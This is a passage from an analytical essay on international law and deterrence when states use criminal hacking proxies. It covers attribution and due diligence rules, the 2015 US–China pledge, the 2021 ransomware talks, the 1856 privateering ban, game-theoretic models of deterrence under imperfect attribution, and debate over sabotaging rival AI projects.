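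The same rules apply to a hidden training run. If A's ministry commissioned the run from a private company, the company's conduct would be attributed to A under Article 8. State ownership of the company would not be enough on its own. The Commission cites a case in which a state-owned oil company seized property, and the tribunal did not hold the state responsible because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct the seizure. But the Commission accepts that courts may disregard a company's separate identity when that identity is only a device for fraud or evasion, which would cover a pure front company.

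### The duty to act against harm from one's territory

Due diligence does not require proof that the attack was attributable to A. The idea goes back to the ICJ's Corfu Channel judgment of 1949. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and the judges could not establish who had laid them. They held Albania responsible anyway, because it must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. They described every state's duty not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

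The duty concerns A's conduct, so A would not breach it just because the attack succeeded. B would have to show that A knew about the gang and failed to take steps within its capacity, such as investigating the gang or seizing servers. A poor country with few trained police could do less than a rich one and still comply.

Governments agree that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for wrongful acts, but not that this is compulsory. The wording comes from one of 11 norms for cyberspace that a UN group of government experts listed in 2015. The norms are not binding in themselves. The group's report also said that "States must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts" with digital technology, a position that similar groups took in 2013 and 2021. The word "must" adds little here, since a state that commits a wrongful act through a proxy is already breaking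 the law.

Most states that have published a legal position on cyberspace consider due diligence binding there, as do the European Union and the African Union in their common positions. France and Switzerland also say that a breach can justify countermeasures. The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not accept that due diligence is a customary rule. If B were Britain, it would have trouble accusing A of breaking a rule that Britain itself does not accept.

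Even governments that accept the duty disagree about what it requires. Some would require proof that A actually knew about the gang, while others would accept that A should have known. It is also unclear whether a state must try to prevent attacks or only stop those it learns about. Governments are continuing the discussion in the UN Global Mechanism, a permanent forum that began work in March 2026. Chatham House expects little progress there on holding states to account for proxies, because the disagreements that held up its predecessor remain.

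### What B would have to prove

Before the International Court of Justice, the party that asserts a fact must normally prove it. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the court required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity and applied the same standard to attribution, according to its *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007). For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

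A blackout is less grave than genocide, so a court might accept somewhat weaker proof. But the report from B's informer raised the probability of A's guilt to only 0.63, which would still be far too low. B might also refuse to let the informer testify.

The best evidence of instructions would be in A's files. In the Bosnian case, Serbia refused to produce the full text of certain documents, and the judges turned down Bosnia's requests for unedited copies. In his dissent, Vice-President Al-Khasawneh argued that the refusal should at least have led the judges to use other evidence more liberally. If future judges took the same approach as the majority, A could withhold its intelligence records and still benefit from B's lack of proof.

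B may never get a hearing. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and a state accused of sponsoring hackers has little reason to accept it. No international court had heard a cyber dispute when Chatham House published its study. Governments rarely mention international law when they publicly blame a state for hacking, partly to keep the legal status of their own cyber operations ambiguous.

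### What B may lawfully do

B can protest, expel diplomats or break off talks without a legal finding. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful steps retorsion. B can also freeze the assets of gang members, as the EU did with Vitaly Kovalev without alleging any link to the Russian state.

Countermeasures go further, because they are acts that would normally be illegal but become lawful as a response to another state's wrongful act. B might freeze money belonging to A's government, withhold information it had agreed to share with A, or disable servers in A that the attackers were using. Several states, including the United States, Britain and Japan, accept that states may use countermeasures against cyber operations, while China, Brazil and Cuba are more cautious.

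Under the Articles, B must direct the countermeasure at the responsible state and use it to make that state comply with its obligations, not to punish it. The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and reversible as far as possible, and it must not involve the threat or use of force. B must first call on A to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. It must stop once A has complied. If B has blamed the wrong state, Article 22 does not protect it, and the countermeasure is B's own breach.

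An attack serious enough to count as an "armed attack" could allow B to use force in self-defence. States and scholars disagree about whether B could strike a gang in A if the attack is not attributable to A.

B could also plead necessity without having to show that any state was behind the attack. If the gang were about to shut down B's hospitals, B might disable the gang's servers in A's territory. Disabling them would have to be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it would have to avoid seriously harming an essential interest of A or of other states. The plea would be much harder to use after the blackout was over.

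### When A has breached only due diligence

Suppose B can prove that A protected the gang but not that A ordered the attack. B could demand that A investigate, arrest the members and prevent further attacks, but it could not claim that A had broken a promise not to use AI agents, because the agents belonged to the gang.

Any countermeasure would have to reflect how serious A's failure to act was, and that failure is normally less serious than ordering a blackout. Some scholars think B could also act directly against the gang, to make up for the policing A neglected, but this is unsettled. A government that denies the duty exists would have no breach to base a countermeasure on and could rely only on retorsion, sanctions or necessity.

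Compensation is also harder to get. In 2007 the ICJ judges found by twelve votes to three that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, but they ordered no payment because they saw no proven causal link between that failure and the losses. They treated their declaration of the violation as a sufficient remedy. B would similarly have to show that a timely arrest would have saved its power supply. The judges did order Serbia to hand over people accused of genocide to the Yugoslav tribunal, including the Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladić. An order to arrest the gang might be more useful to B than money.

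### Whether the tests are too strict

The Commission chose not to make states responsible for everything their citizens and companies do, though this is possible in theory. According to another passage that IHRDA reproduces, it wanted to limit responsibility to the state's own conduct and to respect people's autonomy. Without that limit, a government could face countermeasures over a fraud it had never heard of, or might watch its citizens more closely to avoid them. The limit also protects B, because some of the world's criminals live there and A could use a looser rule to blame B for their attacks.

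Critics reply that the limit gives sponsors a "normative safe zone", a phrase Chatham House quotes. Courts developed the tests when proxies fought with guns and tanks, which few besides states could supply, so a sponsor that armed a group also gained some control over it. A gang can now rent ransomware or download an open-weight model without any state's help, and a sponsor can benefit from the gang's attacks without controlling it. Some critics therefore propose overall control or an even looser "soft control" test for cyber operations. Al-Khasawneh made a related argument about Bosnia, that overall control should be enough where the state and the group shared an ethnicity and the purpose of committing international crimes.

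The critics are right about the safe zone, but the overall control test would close little of it. A state that merely protects a gang does not help plan its operations, so it would escape responsibility under the looser test as easily as under the strict one. A "soft control" test might cover such a state, but judges would then have to decide how much encouragement or indulgence amounts to control. Any looser rule would also apply to every state, including the United States when it arms rebels and Ukraine when it encourages volunteers to hack Russian targets.

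Chatham House expects changes to the attribution rules to take years and to meet resistance from states that benefit from the current ones. It recommends focusing on a state's responsibility for harbouring or inciting hackers on its territory. That would cover the protected gang without making A responsible for criminals its police had never heard of. It would work only if governments such as those of the United States and Britain accepted the same duty themselves.

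## Earlier agreements that proxies could evade

The general rules of state responsibility do not cover most of what a sponsor does for a criminal proxy, so an agreement meant to cover proxies needs its own wording. The United States and China tried such wording in September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of business secrets by hacking. The United States and Russia held talks about ransomware in 2021. In 1856, seven powers gave up privateers, private ships licensed to raid enemy trade.

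### The US–China pledge of 2015

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) limits the pledge to theft intended to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. The pledge did not cover spying for national security, which suited American officials because they regard such spying as normal between states.

To show a breach, an accuser would have to prove that hackers stole commercial secrets, that the other government carried out or knowingly supported the theft, and that it meant to help its companies compete. Knowing support is much easier to prove than effective control. A ministry that regularly bought stolen designs from a contractor would be supporting theft even if it never chose a victim. The commercial purpose is harder to prove, because a stolen navigation program could guide a missile or an airliner, and the victim rarely learns who received it.

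The two governments promised to answer each other's requests for information, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline, but they did not agree to any inspections. A separate group of experts on norms met only once, in May 2016, according to Segal's 2022 testimony to a US congressional commission, *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge*.

Xi had good reason to agree. Over the summer, American newspapers had reported that Obama was ready to sanction Chinese state companies and senior officials over cyber theft. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate (Segal and Laskai, *A New Old Threat*).

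The best public measurement of what happened next is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), which reviewed 72 hacking groups that the security company suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It found 262 break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them at American organisations and the rest mostly in 25 other countries. The number active each month fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. Because a break-in could last for months, the same one may appear in several monthly counts.

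The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* puts the number of active operations at about two dozen when the two presidents reached their agreement. On these figures, roughly 70 per cent of the decline came before the pledge. FireEye also noticed a further dip just before Xi's visit, and suggested that someone may have arranged it to avoid bad publicity during the summit.

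FireEye offers several causes for the decline and does not try to measure the effect of each. Xi was centralising the army's hacking and punishing officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Security companies had exposed Chinese military hackers in detail. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five army officers, and the decline began within weeks. The timing fits the charges well as a cause, but it also fits Xi's anti-corruption campaign, which was already under way.

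The timing of the decline fits the army's formal reorganisation less well. The Strategic Support Force, which took over the army's cyber operations, was created on 31 December 2015, a year and a half after the numbers began to fall. The new force could help explain why they stayed low, but it could explain the start of the decline only if units were already winding down in preparation.

The corruption campaign is the most interesting of these explanations for a study of proxies. If officers had been hacking on the side, Xi had a principal–agent problem of his own and would have wanted to deal with it whatever Obama asked for. The decline may also have been smaller than FireEye's figures suggested. They came from its own customers and investigations, so FireEye could have mistaken hackers who had become better at hiding for hackers who had stopped.

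### APT10 and the Ministry of State Security

Segal and Laskai think Beijing may never have intended to give up commercial hacking. On this view, it had already planned to move the work from the army's relatively noisy hackers to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security (MSS), and the pledge let it get diplomatic credit for the change. The army could then concentrate on preparing for war, and the United States would catch fewer thieves. The ministry's use of contractors such as i-Soon would also distance the state further from the theft.

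In December 2018 American prosecutors charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, who worked for the Tianjin company Huaying Haitai. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* alleges that they belonged to the hacking group APT10 and acted "in association with" the Tianjin bureau of China's Ministry of State Security. From about 2014 the group broke into managed service providers, companies that run other organisations' computer systems, and used them to reach clients in at least 12 countries. The victims included a global bank, a biotechnology company and a mining company. In an earlier campaign the group allegedly stole hundreds of gigabytes of data from technology companies and US government agencies.

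If the charges are true, a company working with the MSS kept stealing business data after the pledge. The charges don't show that the MSS took over the army's work, because prosecutors date APT10's activity back to 2006, years before the pledge. Better evidence of a transfer comes from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which interviewed officials and security companies in several countries. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the institute found in 2018 that much of the responsibility for industrial espionage had passed from the army to the MSS, and that China was clearly or probably breaking its promises to the United States, Australia and Germany.

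Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, told reporters that the conduct alleged against APT10 broke the 2015 commitment. His main evidence for the purpose of the hacking, in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, was that many of the companies Chinese defendants had recently targeted were in industries that Beijing's "Made in China 2025" plan promotes. This is suggestive, but the Justice Department's announcement does not trace any stolen file to a Chinese company.

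Prosecutors had the opposite problem a year earlier, when they charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and a maker of satellite navigation equipment. Segal and Laskai quote the charges as alleging "commercial advantage and private financial gain", which describes an ordinary crime. A breach of the pledge would require both the commercial purpose and the state's knowing support.

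Observers could therefore accept most of the same facts and still disagree about compliance. In April 2018, CNAS (2018) found fairly limited evidence of intrusions that blatantly violated the agreement's terms, and attributed this to the ambiguity of those terms. Three months later, the head of US counterintelligence said the agreement had produced only a "lull", Defense One (2018) reported. CNAS was assessing whether anyone could demonstrate a violation, while the counterintelligence chief, who had access to secret evidence, was judging whether the theft had stopped.

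A second explanation for the return of hacking is that Donald Trump's tariffs and investment restrictions left China with little to gain from keeping its word. These measures may have encouraged more theft, but they can't be the whole explanation, because APT10's campaign against service providers had been running since 2014. Segal and Laskai note that Chinese attacks on Southeast Asia increased in 2015 while those on the United States declined, which suggests Beijing was responding to American pressure rather than accepting a general rule.

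FireEye counted only groups it linked to China, so it did not test whether the United States was complying with the agreement. Chinese officials had called the American distinction between kinds of spying hypocritical, especially after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance. Segal adds that several close American allies engage in economic espionage themselves. In November 2025, *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025) still described Chinese intelligence agencies and nominally private firms as parts of one system for stealing American technology.

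### The ransomware talks of 2021

In May 2021 a ransomware gang called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The company shut down its distribution, and filling stations along the East Coast ran short. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin discussed the attack in Geneva on 16 June. Putin denied that the Russian government was involved, according to S&P Global (2021), and Biden didn't claim that it was. He told reporters, "I don't think they planned it, in this case," according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Press Conference* (2021).

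Biden's demand applied whether or not a state sponsored the attackers. He said that responsible countries had to act against ransomware criminals on their territory, and he gave Putin a list of 16 types of critical infrastructure that should be off limits to any attack. American policy already defined these sectors as critical. They include food, information technology, commercial buildings, energy and water, so few large American companies fell outside the list.

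Putin made no public promise to enforce it. The two presidents agreed only that experts would work out what was off limits and follow up on particular cases. Nobody set a required number of arrests or a permitted level of attacks. Biden said success would be easy to judge, because Russia would either act against the criminals or not, and that the result would be clear within six months to a year.

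About two weeks later, REvil, another Russian-speaking gang, attacked companies around the world through the software supplier Kaseya. The experts' talks continued anyway, led by Oleg Khramov of Russia's Security Council and Anne Neuberger of the US National Security Council. By September the two countries were again exchanging evidence under a 1999 legal assistance treaty that had been almost dormant for years. *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy*, by the Russian think tank PIR Center, says the American material allowed the Russian authorities to start acting against Evil Corp, TrickBot and REvil. That claim is hard to reconcile with the NCA's account, in which a former FSB official was using his influence to protect Evil Corp's leaders.

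On 14 January 2022 the FSB raided 25 addresses and detained 14 people it linked to REvil. It seized 426 million roubles, $600,000, €500,000 and 20 expensive cars, MSSP Alert reported. The FSB said it had acted at the request of American authorities. In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022), an unnamed US official said that one of the men was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack, and credited the arrests to Biden's diplomacy and to information the United States had shared. DarkSide had carried out that attack, but Security Affairs reported that the man was also involved with REvil.

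Russia invaded Ukraine less than six weeks after the raids, and the talks ended. Khramov said the White House had closed the channel unilaterally, according to TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*. An American spokesperson said only that the group had not met since the war began, according to CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a dead end, Russian media reports*. The two governments agree on when the cooperation stopped, and the American spokesperson did not dispute Khramov's claim about who stopped it.

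The criminal cases shrank after the channel closed. By mid-2025 only eight of the 14 detainees had come before a court. The Record's *Four REvil members sentenced to more than four years in prison* reported that a military court in St Petersburg sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years in October 2024. In June 2025 another four received five-year sentences but were released because of the time they had already spent in detention. They were convicted of fraud with stolen payment cards, mostly belonging to Americans, and not of REvil's ransomware attacks, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025). The court also confiscated cash and cars.

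One lawyer told the Russian press that the defendants' experience would be useful to the special services against Ukrainian hackers. There is no public evidence that the services took up the suggestion.

The raids are good evidence that the Russian state can find and arrest members of a prominent gang. It did so within seven months of the summit, once it had American evidence and a diplomatic reason to act. This would matter in a due diligence argument, because after Washington handed over names, Moscow could no longer claim that it didn't know about those people.

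The arrests are much weaker evidence that Russia could end ransomware attacks from its territory. REvil had already shut down in 2021, so the number of attacks the raids prevented is unknown, and SC Media later reported that the gang had re-emerged. Many affiliates live outside Russia or can join another gang. The arrests also do not show that officials had directed REvil, since a state can usually arrest criminals it has never worked with.

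Russia had also gained something to bargain with, and a government that can trade arrests for concessions has a reason not to arrest everyone at once. Interfax (2025) reported that in December 2025 Khramov was still citing the group's elimination as the result of cooperation, and that he said cooperation could resume if Washington wanted it.

### Privateers and the Paris Declaration of 1856

A privateer was a privately owned armed ship with a government licence, called a letter of marque, to capture enemy merchant vessels in wartime. The owner paid for the ship and its crew, so the government acquired a raiding fleet at very little cost. He usually posted a bond for good behaviour, and a prize court had to rule each capture lawful before he could sell the vessel. In the War of 1812 American privateers took well over a thousand British merchant ships, far more than the US Navy.

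Britain, France, Russia, Prussia, Austria, Sardinia and the Ottoman Empire signed the Paris Declaration on 16 April 1856, after the Crimean War. Its first rule is "Privateering is, and remains, abolished." The other rules protected neutral countries' trade and required blockades to be effective. The declaration bound only the states that joined and provided for no inspectors or penalties.

Britain had the world's largest navy and merchant fleet, so it needed privateers less than any other country and had the most to lose from them. In exchange for their abolition, it gave up its practice of seizing enemy goods from neutral ships, which other trading nations had resented for generations. Navies had also become permanent professional services, and privateers competed with them for sailors and chased rich cargoes rather than the targets an admiral would choose. Britain and France had already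 fought the Crimean War without licensing any privateers.

Most maritime states soon joined, but the United States, Spain and Mexico did not. William Marcy, the US secretary of state, argued that a country with a small navy needed its merchant ships to defend it. He offered to sign if the powers would also ban navies from capturing private property at sea, apart from contraband. The powers did not adopt his proposal, which would have taken away the advantage of a large navy too. Spain and Mexico joined in the early twentieth century, but the United States never has.

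The United States regretted its position within five years. When the Confederacy licensed privateers against Northern ships in 1861, the United States offered to join the declaration, but Britain and France would not let it apply to the war already under way. Abraham Lincoln's government threatened to treat captured privateers as pirates, but backed down when the Confederacy threatened to retaliate against Union prisoners. Port closures and the Union blockade hurt the privateers more than this threat did. Britain and other neutral countries closed their ports to captured ships while the Union navy blockaded the South, so Confederate owners had few places left to sell what they took.

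None of the seven original signatories licensed privateers again. Prussia came closest in 1870, during its war with France, when it invited shipowners to put their vessels into a "volunteer navy" and offered rewards for destroying French warships. France protested that this was privateering by another name. British government lawyers disagreed because the ships would have served under naval command. The plan came to nothing, but if the lawyers were right, a state could keep using private raiders as long as it took formal responsibility for them.

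Florian Egloff's *Semi-State Actors in Cybersecurity* (2022) makes the fullest comparison between these raiders and modern hackers. Egloff places privateers and the old chartered trading companies between the state's own forces and independent pirates, and looks for groups in a similar position today. Their incentives are similar. A privateer, like a ransomware gang, lived on what it took, served its government's interests only while they matched its own, and could turn to plain robbery when the war ended.

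The declaration against privateering is a poor precedent for the attribution problem. A privateer wanted everyone to know who had licensed him, because without the licence his captors could hang him as a pirate. His victims' government could therefore identify the sponsor by reading the licence. A state that sponsors a gang merely by leaving it alone issues no such document. Privateers' ships also needed harbours and buyers that navies could watch. Hackers need neither a port nor a prize court, although they do need ways to turn stolen money into cash.

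Francis Drake is a closer match for the deniable hacker. In the sixteenth century, Elizabeth I of England profited from his raids on Spanish ships and colonies while England and Spain were formally at peace, and she could disown him if necessary. By the time the Paris Declaration abolished privateering in 1856, nearly three centuries later, governments had already brought most private raiders under licences and courts, so they could identify what they were abolishing. The American companies that may attack foreign criminals under Trump's memorandum of August 2026 resemble those later privateers more than any Russian gang does, because they too have their government's open permission.

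### Why three cases are a thin record

The governments that restrained their proxies did so for their own reasons. Xi wanted control of his army's hackers, Moscow wanted something from Washington, and Britain wanted safe trade. Restraint lasted longest for privateering, where those reasons did not depend on a single summit or relationship. None of the agreements had a body to check compliance. FireEye was a private company that counted the break-ins it happened to see. Biden proposed to judge Russia by watching what it did, and the signatories of 1856 relied on privateers being hard to hide.

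The proxies also depended on things that governments could take away. Privateers needed ports where they could sell their captures, Chinese contractors needed official customers, and REvil's members needed Russia to leave them alone. Sponsors could withdraw this support quickly, but in 1861 neutral countries also did much of the damage to privateering, without anyone having to prove a particular privateer's guilt.

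These cases are a weak basis for a general rule, since two involve accusations by the United States against a rival and the oldest concerns wooden ships. Better-known arms control agreements offer little guidance on proxies. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sensitive exports, and the violations it describes were committed by states themselves. Iran hid nuclear facilities until an exiled opposition group revealed them in 2002, and defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. The A.Q. Khan network is the obvious case of private suppliers undermining arms control, but the treaty it undermined was not written with such a network in mind.

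In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* (2023), Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, expects governments to treat national security AI more like hacking than nuclear weapons. Without an international crisis, Deeks predicts, small groups of like-minded states will set their own standards and use spying, sanctions and prosecutions against rivals who ignore them. If that is right, the 2015 pledge and the ransomware talks are closer to a likely AI agreement than the Paris Declaration is. The pledge and the talks both depended on goodwill that lasted less than three years.

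## Deterring and punishing when the sponsor is uncertain

Once goodwill is gone, A will keep a promise only if breaking it would probably do A more harm than good. B can threaten to punish a breach, but the threat works only if A's behaviour changes A's chance of being punished. If A expects to be blamed whatever it does, the threat gives it no reason to comply.

### The arithmetic of a threat

Suppose A values blacking out B's power company at 10 and would lose 30 if B punished A. If A uses its own military hackers, there is a 0.60 chance that B will gather enough evidence and punish A. If A does nothing, the chance is still 0.05, because B might fall for a false flag. Attacking therefore adds 0.55 to A's chance of punishment, which raises A's expected loss by 16.5 (0.55 × 30). That is more than A would gain, so the threat deters A.

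If A uses the gang instead, B's chance of tracing the attack to A and punishing A falls to 0.25. Attacking now raises A's chance of being punished by only 0.20. That adds 6 to A's expected penalty, less than the gain of 10, so A still gains by attacking. To deter A, B would have to raise the penalty above 50. In general, a threat deters an attack when the penalty, multiplied by the difference between the chance of punishment if guilty and the chance if innocent, is greater than the gain.

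The figures are invented, but they show what happens when B tries the obvious remedies.

| Case | Chance of punishment if A is guilty | Chance if A is innocent | Penalty | Expected cost of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own hackers | 0.60 | 0.05 | 30 | 16.5 |
| The gang | 0.25 | 0.05 | 30 | 6 |
| The gang; B raises the penalty | 0.25 | 0.05 | 50 | 10 |
| The gang; B accepts weaker evidence | 0.40 | 0.25 | 30 | 4.5 |
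| The gang; B raises the penalty but demands stronger evidence | 0.20 | 0.03 | 50 | 8.5 |

If B accepts weaker evidence, it punishes a guilty A more often, but it also punishes an innocent A five times as often. A then has less to lose by attacking, because it is more likely to be punished even if it doesn't attack.

A heavier penalty does more harm if A is innocent, so B must be surer before it acts, as the Bayesian calculation about the blackout showed. If B responds by demanding stronger evidence, A's expected loss from attacking drops to 8.5, and B would have to raise the penalty again, to about 59. An innocent A that loses 50 may also retaliate, and a third state that wants to hurt A has more reason to plant evidence against it. The law also requires countermeasures to be proportionate to the injury.

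B could get the same result with better evidence. With the penalty still at 30, B would need to raise the chance of punishing a guilty A from 0.25 to just over 0.38. A's gain may also be smaller when it uses a gang, because the gang might bungle the attack or demand a ransom that A never wanted. If the attack were worth only 5 to A, the original threat would deter A.

AI could make even direct attacks harder to deter. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that confident attribution may become impossible, and that an aggressor who does not expect to be caught has no punishment to fear. In the example, B could no longer deter attacks by A's own hackers if the 0.60 chance of attribution fell below about 0.38.

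### Hiding behind other suspects

B usually has more than one suspect. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a mathematical model of a defender who faces several possible attackers. Chance gives at most one of them an opportunity to strike. Each attacker privately knows how much it would gain from an attack, relative to the harm from retaliation, which is set at 1. The defender then receives a signal, representing all its evidence about whether anyone attacked and who it was, and decides whom to punish.

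Punishing a guilty state brings the defender some benefit, and punishing an innocent one brings a loss equal to 1 minus that benefit. If the benefit is a quarter, the defender retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. An attacker strikes if its gain, as a share of the penalty, is greater than the amount by which attacking raises its chance of facing retaliation. In the earlier example, A's gain of 10 is a third of the penalty of 30, so A is deterred if attacking raises that chance by 0.55 but not if by only 0.20.

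The example held those chances fixed, but in the model they depend on how suspicious the defender is of each state, which in turn depends on how often every other state attacks. If North Korea attacks more often, the defender becomes more likely to blame North Korea for any given attack and less likely to blame Russia. Attacking is then less risky for Russia, so it attacks more. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, all of them therefore attack at least as often as before. Wolitzky told MIT News that a habit of blaming Russia and China first would give North Korea and Iran "impunity".

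The model also lets one attacker imitate another. The imitator prefers to pose as a state that attacks often, or one whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify, because a signal pointing to such a state is especially convincing. The paper cites the Olympic Destroyer attack of 2018, when Russia's GRU used North Korean internet addresses, and American reports that Russian hackers borrowed Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East.

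The model has no proxies, but they would fit easily if ordinary ransomware gangs were added as suspects. Every attack that gangs carry out for their own profit makes B more inclined to see the next one as ordinary crime, which is what A wants. If that is right, police who reduce ordinary ransomware also make it harder for states to hide behind it.

### When better detection makes deterrence worse

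Baliga and colleagues distinguish three mistakes a defender can make, and give a real case of each. In a false alarm, the defender perceives an attack that did not happen. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, but the party's Michigan branch had hired the hackers to simulate an attack. In a detection failure, the defender misses an attack. Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic saboteurs. In a misidentification, the defender blames the wrong party. In 1998 American investigators attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

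In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. So does detecting more attacks, as long as the defender can identify the newly detected attackers reliably, or at least as well as it identified the others. Less obviously, a defender can be better off missing an attack than detecting one it cannot attribute to anyone, because unattributable attacks make the evidence it would otherwise use against someone else less clear.

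Better detection can backfire, as the paper's example shows. Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who was responsible. Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent. At first, Iran misses a third of the attacks from each. The Israeli attacks it detects all look Israeli, while half of the Saudi attacks it detects look Israeli and half are unmistakably Saudi. When an attack looks Israeli, Iran is therefore 76 per cent sure that Israel did it and retaliates against Israel. It also retaliates against Saudi Arabia when an attack is unmistakably Saudi.

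Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi. Iran can no longer be sure who launched the attacks that look Saudi, so it stops punishing them. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking whenever it can. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so Iran becomes less sure who launched those as well and stops retaliating altogether. Israel and Saudi Arabia end up attacking at every opportunity, even though Iran now misses fewer attacks.

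Better evidence can even weaken deterrence. In another example, the United States knows that an apparent attack from North Korean servers is probably genuine but may be a false alarm, and it retaliates often enough that North Korea attacks at only one in four opportunities. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in a quarter of its attacks. The United States always retaliates when they find the code, but when they don't, officials are more inclined to suspect a false alarm and retaliate half as often as before. As a result, North Korea attacks at one in three opportunities.

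B could run into this problem with evidence of orders. Suppose its spies learn to intercept some of the messages in which A's officers give gangs their targets. An intercepted message would make B's case much stronger. Without one, ministers would be more likely than before to conclude that the gang had acted alone, and A would escape punishment that it might have received before B had the intercepts. B could avoid this only by deciding in advance how to respond when it has no message.

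Baliga and colleagues find that a defender does better if it can commit in advance to how it will retaliate. It then retaliates more often after some signals, and each attacker attacks as often as before or less. But after ambiguous signals it may do better to retaliate less, because attacks have become rarer and a larger share of suspicious events are false alarms. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), Baliga and colleagues used this finding to advise the American government to retaliate aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and hold back when it is not. They also advised directing extra threats at the states that are easiest to deter, which are not necessarily the most aggressive. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, found that a defender can sometimes also deter attacks by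 signalling that it is able to retaliate, even if the signals are noisy.

One result seems to support very heavy penalties, but it rests on two assumptions that are unsafe in a dispute between two nuclear powers over a blackout. In the model, giving the defender a harsher way to retaliate never weakens deterrence, while giving it a milder one can, because the defender is tempted to use the milder option when in doubt. The model assumes that the defender can leave the harsher option unused when the evidence is poor. It also assumes that an innocent state cannot strike back, except to the extent that the fixed loss from a mistake accounts for this.

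### Sabotage as a threat against AI projects

A treaty on AI development would need a penalty too, and one proposal is to destroy the project itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect that if one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that this threat would discourage states from trying. The measures would escalate from covert sabotage, which leaves few signs, to open attacks on data centres.

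Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, which its name deliberately recalls. A country under nuclear attack can see the missiles coming and knows who fired them. AI development has no equally obvious moment for a rival to act, and rivals may not be able to see all of it. An attack that uses AI could also imitate another country's coding style or way of working, so the victim might not know whom to punish. Wildeford and Delaney add that sabotage would be very risky for the saboteur, because the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyber-attack with nuclear weapons.

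Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to this and other criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that MAIM is a form of pre-emption and that the critics are wrongly judging it as retaliation. A rival attacks the project because the project is dangerous, not in response to an earlier attack, so the rival has no attacker to identify. The state running the project doesn't need to know who would sabotage it either, because the risk that somebody will is enough to discourage it.

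That is a good answer to the objection as Wildeford and Delaney put it, but other attribution problems remain. If A hides a banned training run behind front companies in a third country, B has to know which data centres to sabotage and whose they are. If B often gets this wrong, companies that have nothing to do with A will suffer, and A will learn that staying within the treaty doesn't protect its laboratories. In the terms of the earlier example, the chance of punishment if innocent rises, which weakens the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that the most advanced projects need data centres too large and hot to hide easily. If they are right, B would make fewer mistakes.

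Covert sabotage also makes a poor warning. If A's engineers attribute a failed run to bad chips, as the Iranians attributed their centrifuge failures to faulty parts, A loses time but does not learn that it has crossed a line. If A's leaders do suspect sabotage, they may blame the wrong country. A state that wanted A and B to fight could damage A's data centre and leave B to take the blame. The saboteur would also have good reason to use a proxy, so a MAIM regime could increase demand for the deniable hackers that an AI agreement would be trying to suppress.

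Hendrycks and Khoja reply to worries about escalation that the danger comes from the race for superintelligence itself, and that MAIM would reduce it through agreed steps, regular talks and verification. They argue that vague threats can work, since nobody has taken down the American power grid even though Washington has never said exactly how it would respond. Volt Typhoon's preparations weaken this example, because they suggest that an attacker may be waiting for a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that a race would also raise the risk of war, but calls escalation a substantive downside of deterrence. It notes that MAIM can work only if the governments concerned believe there is a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation.

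### What police operations did to ransomware

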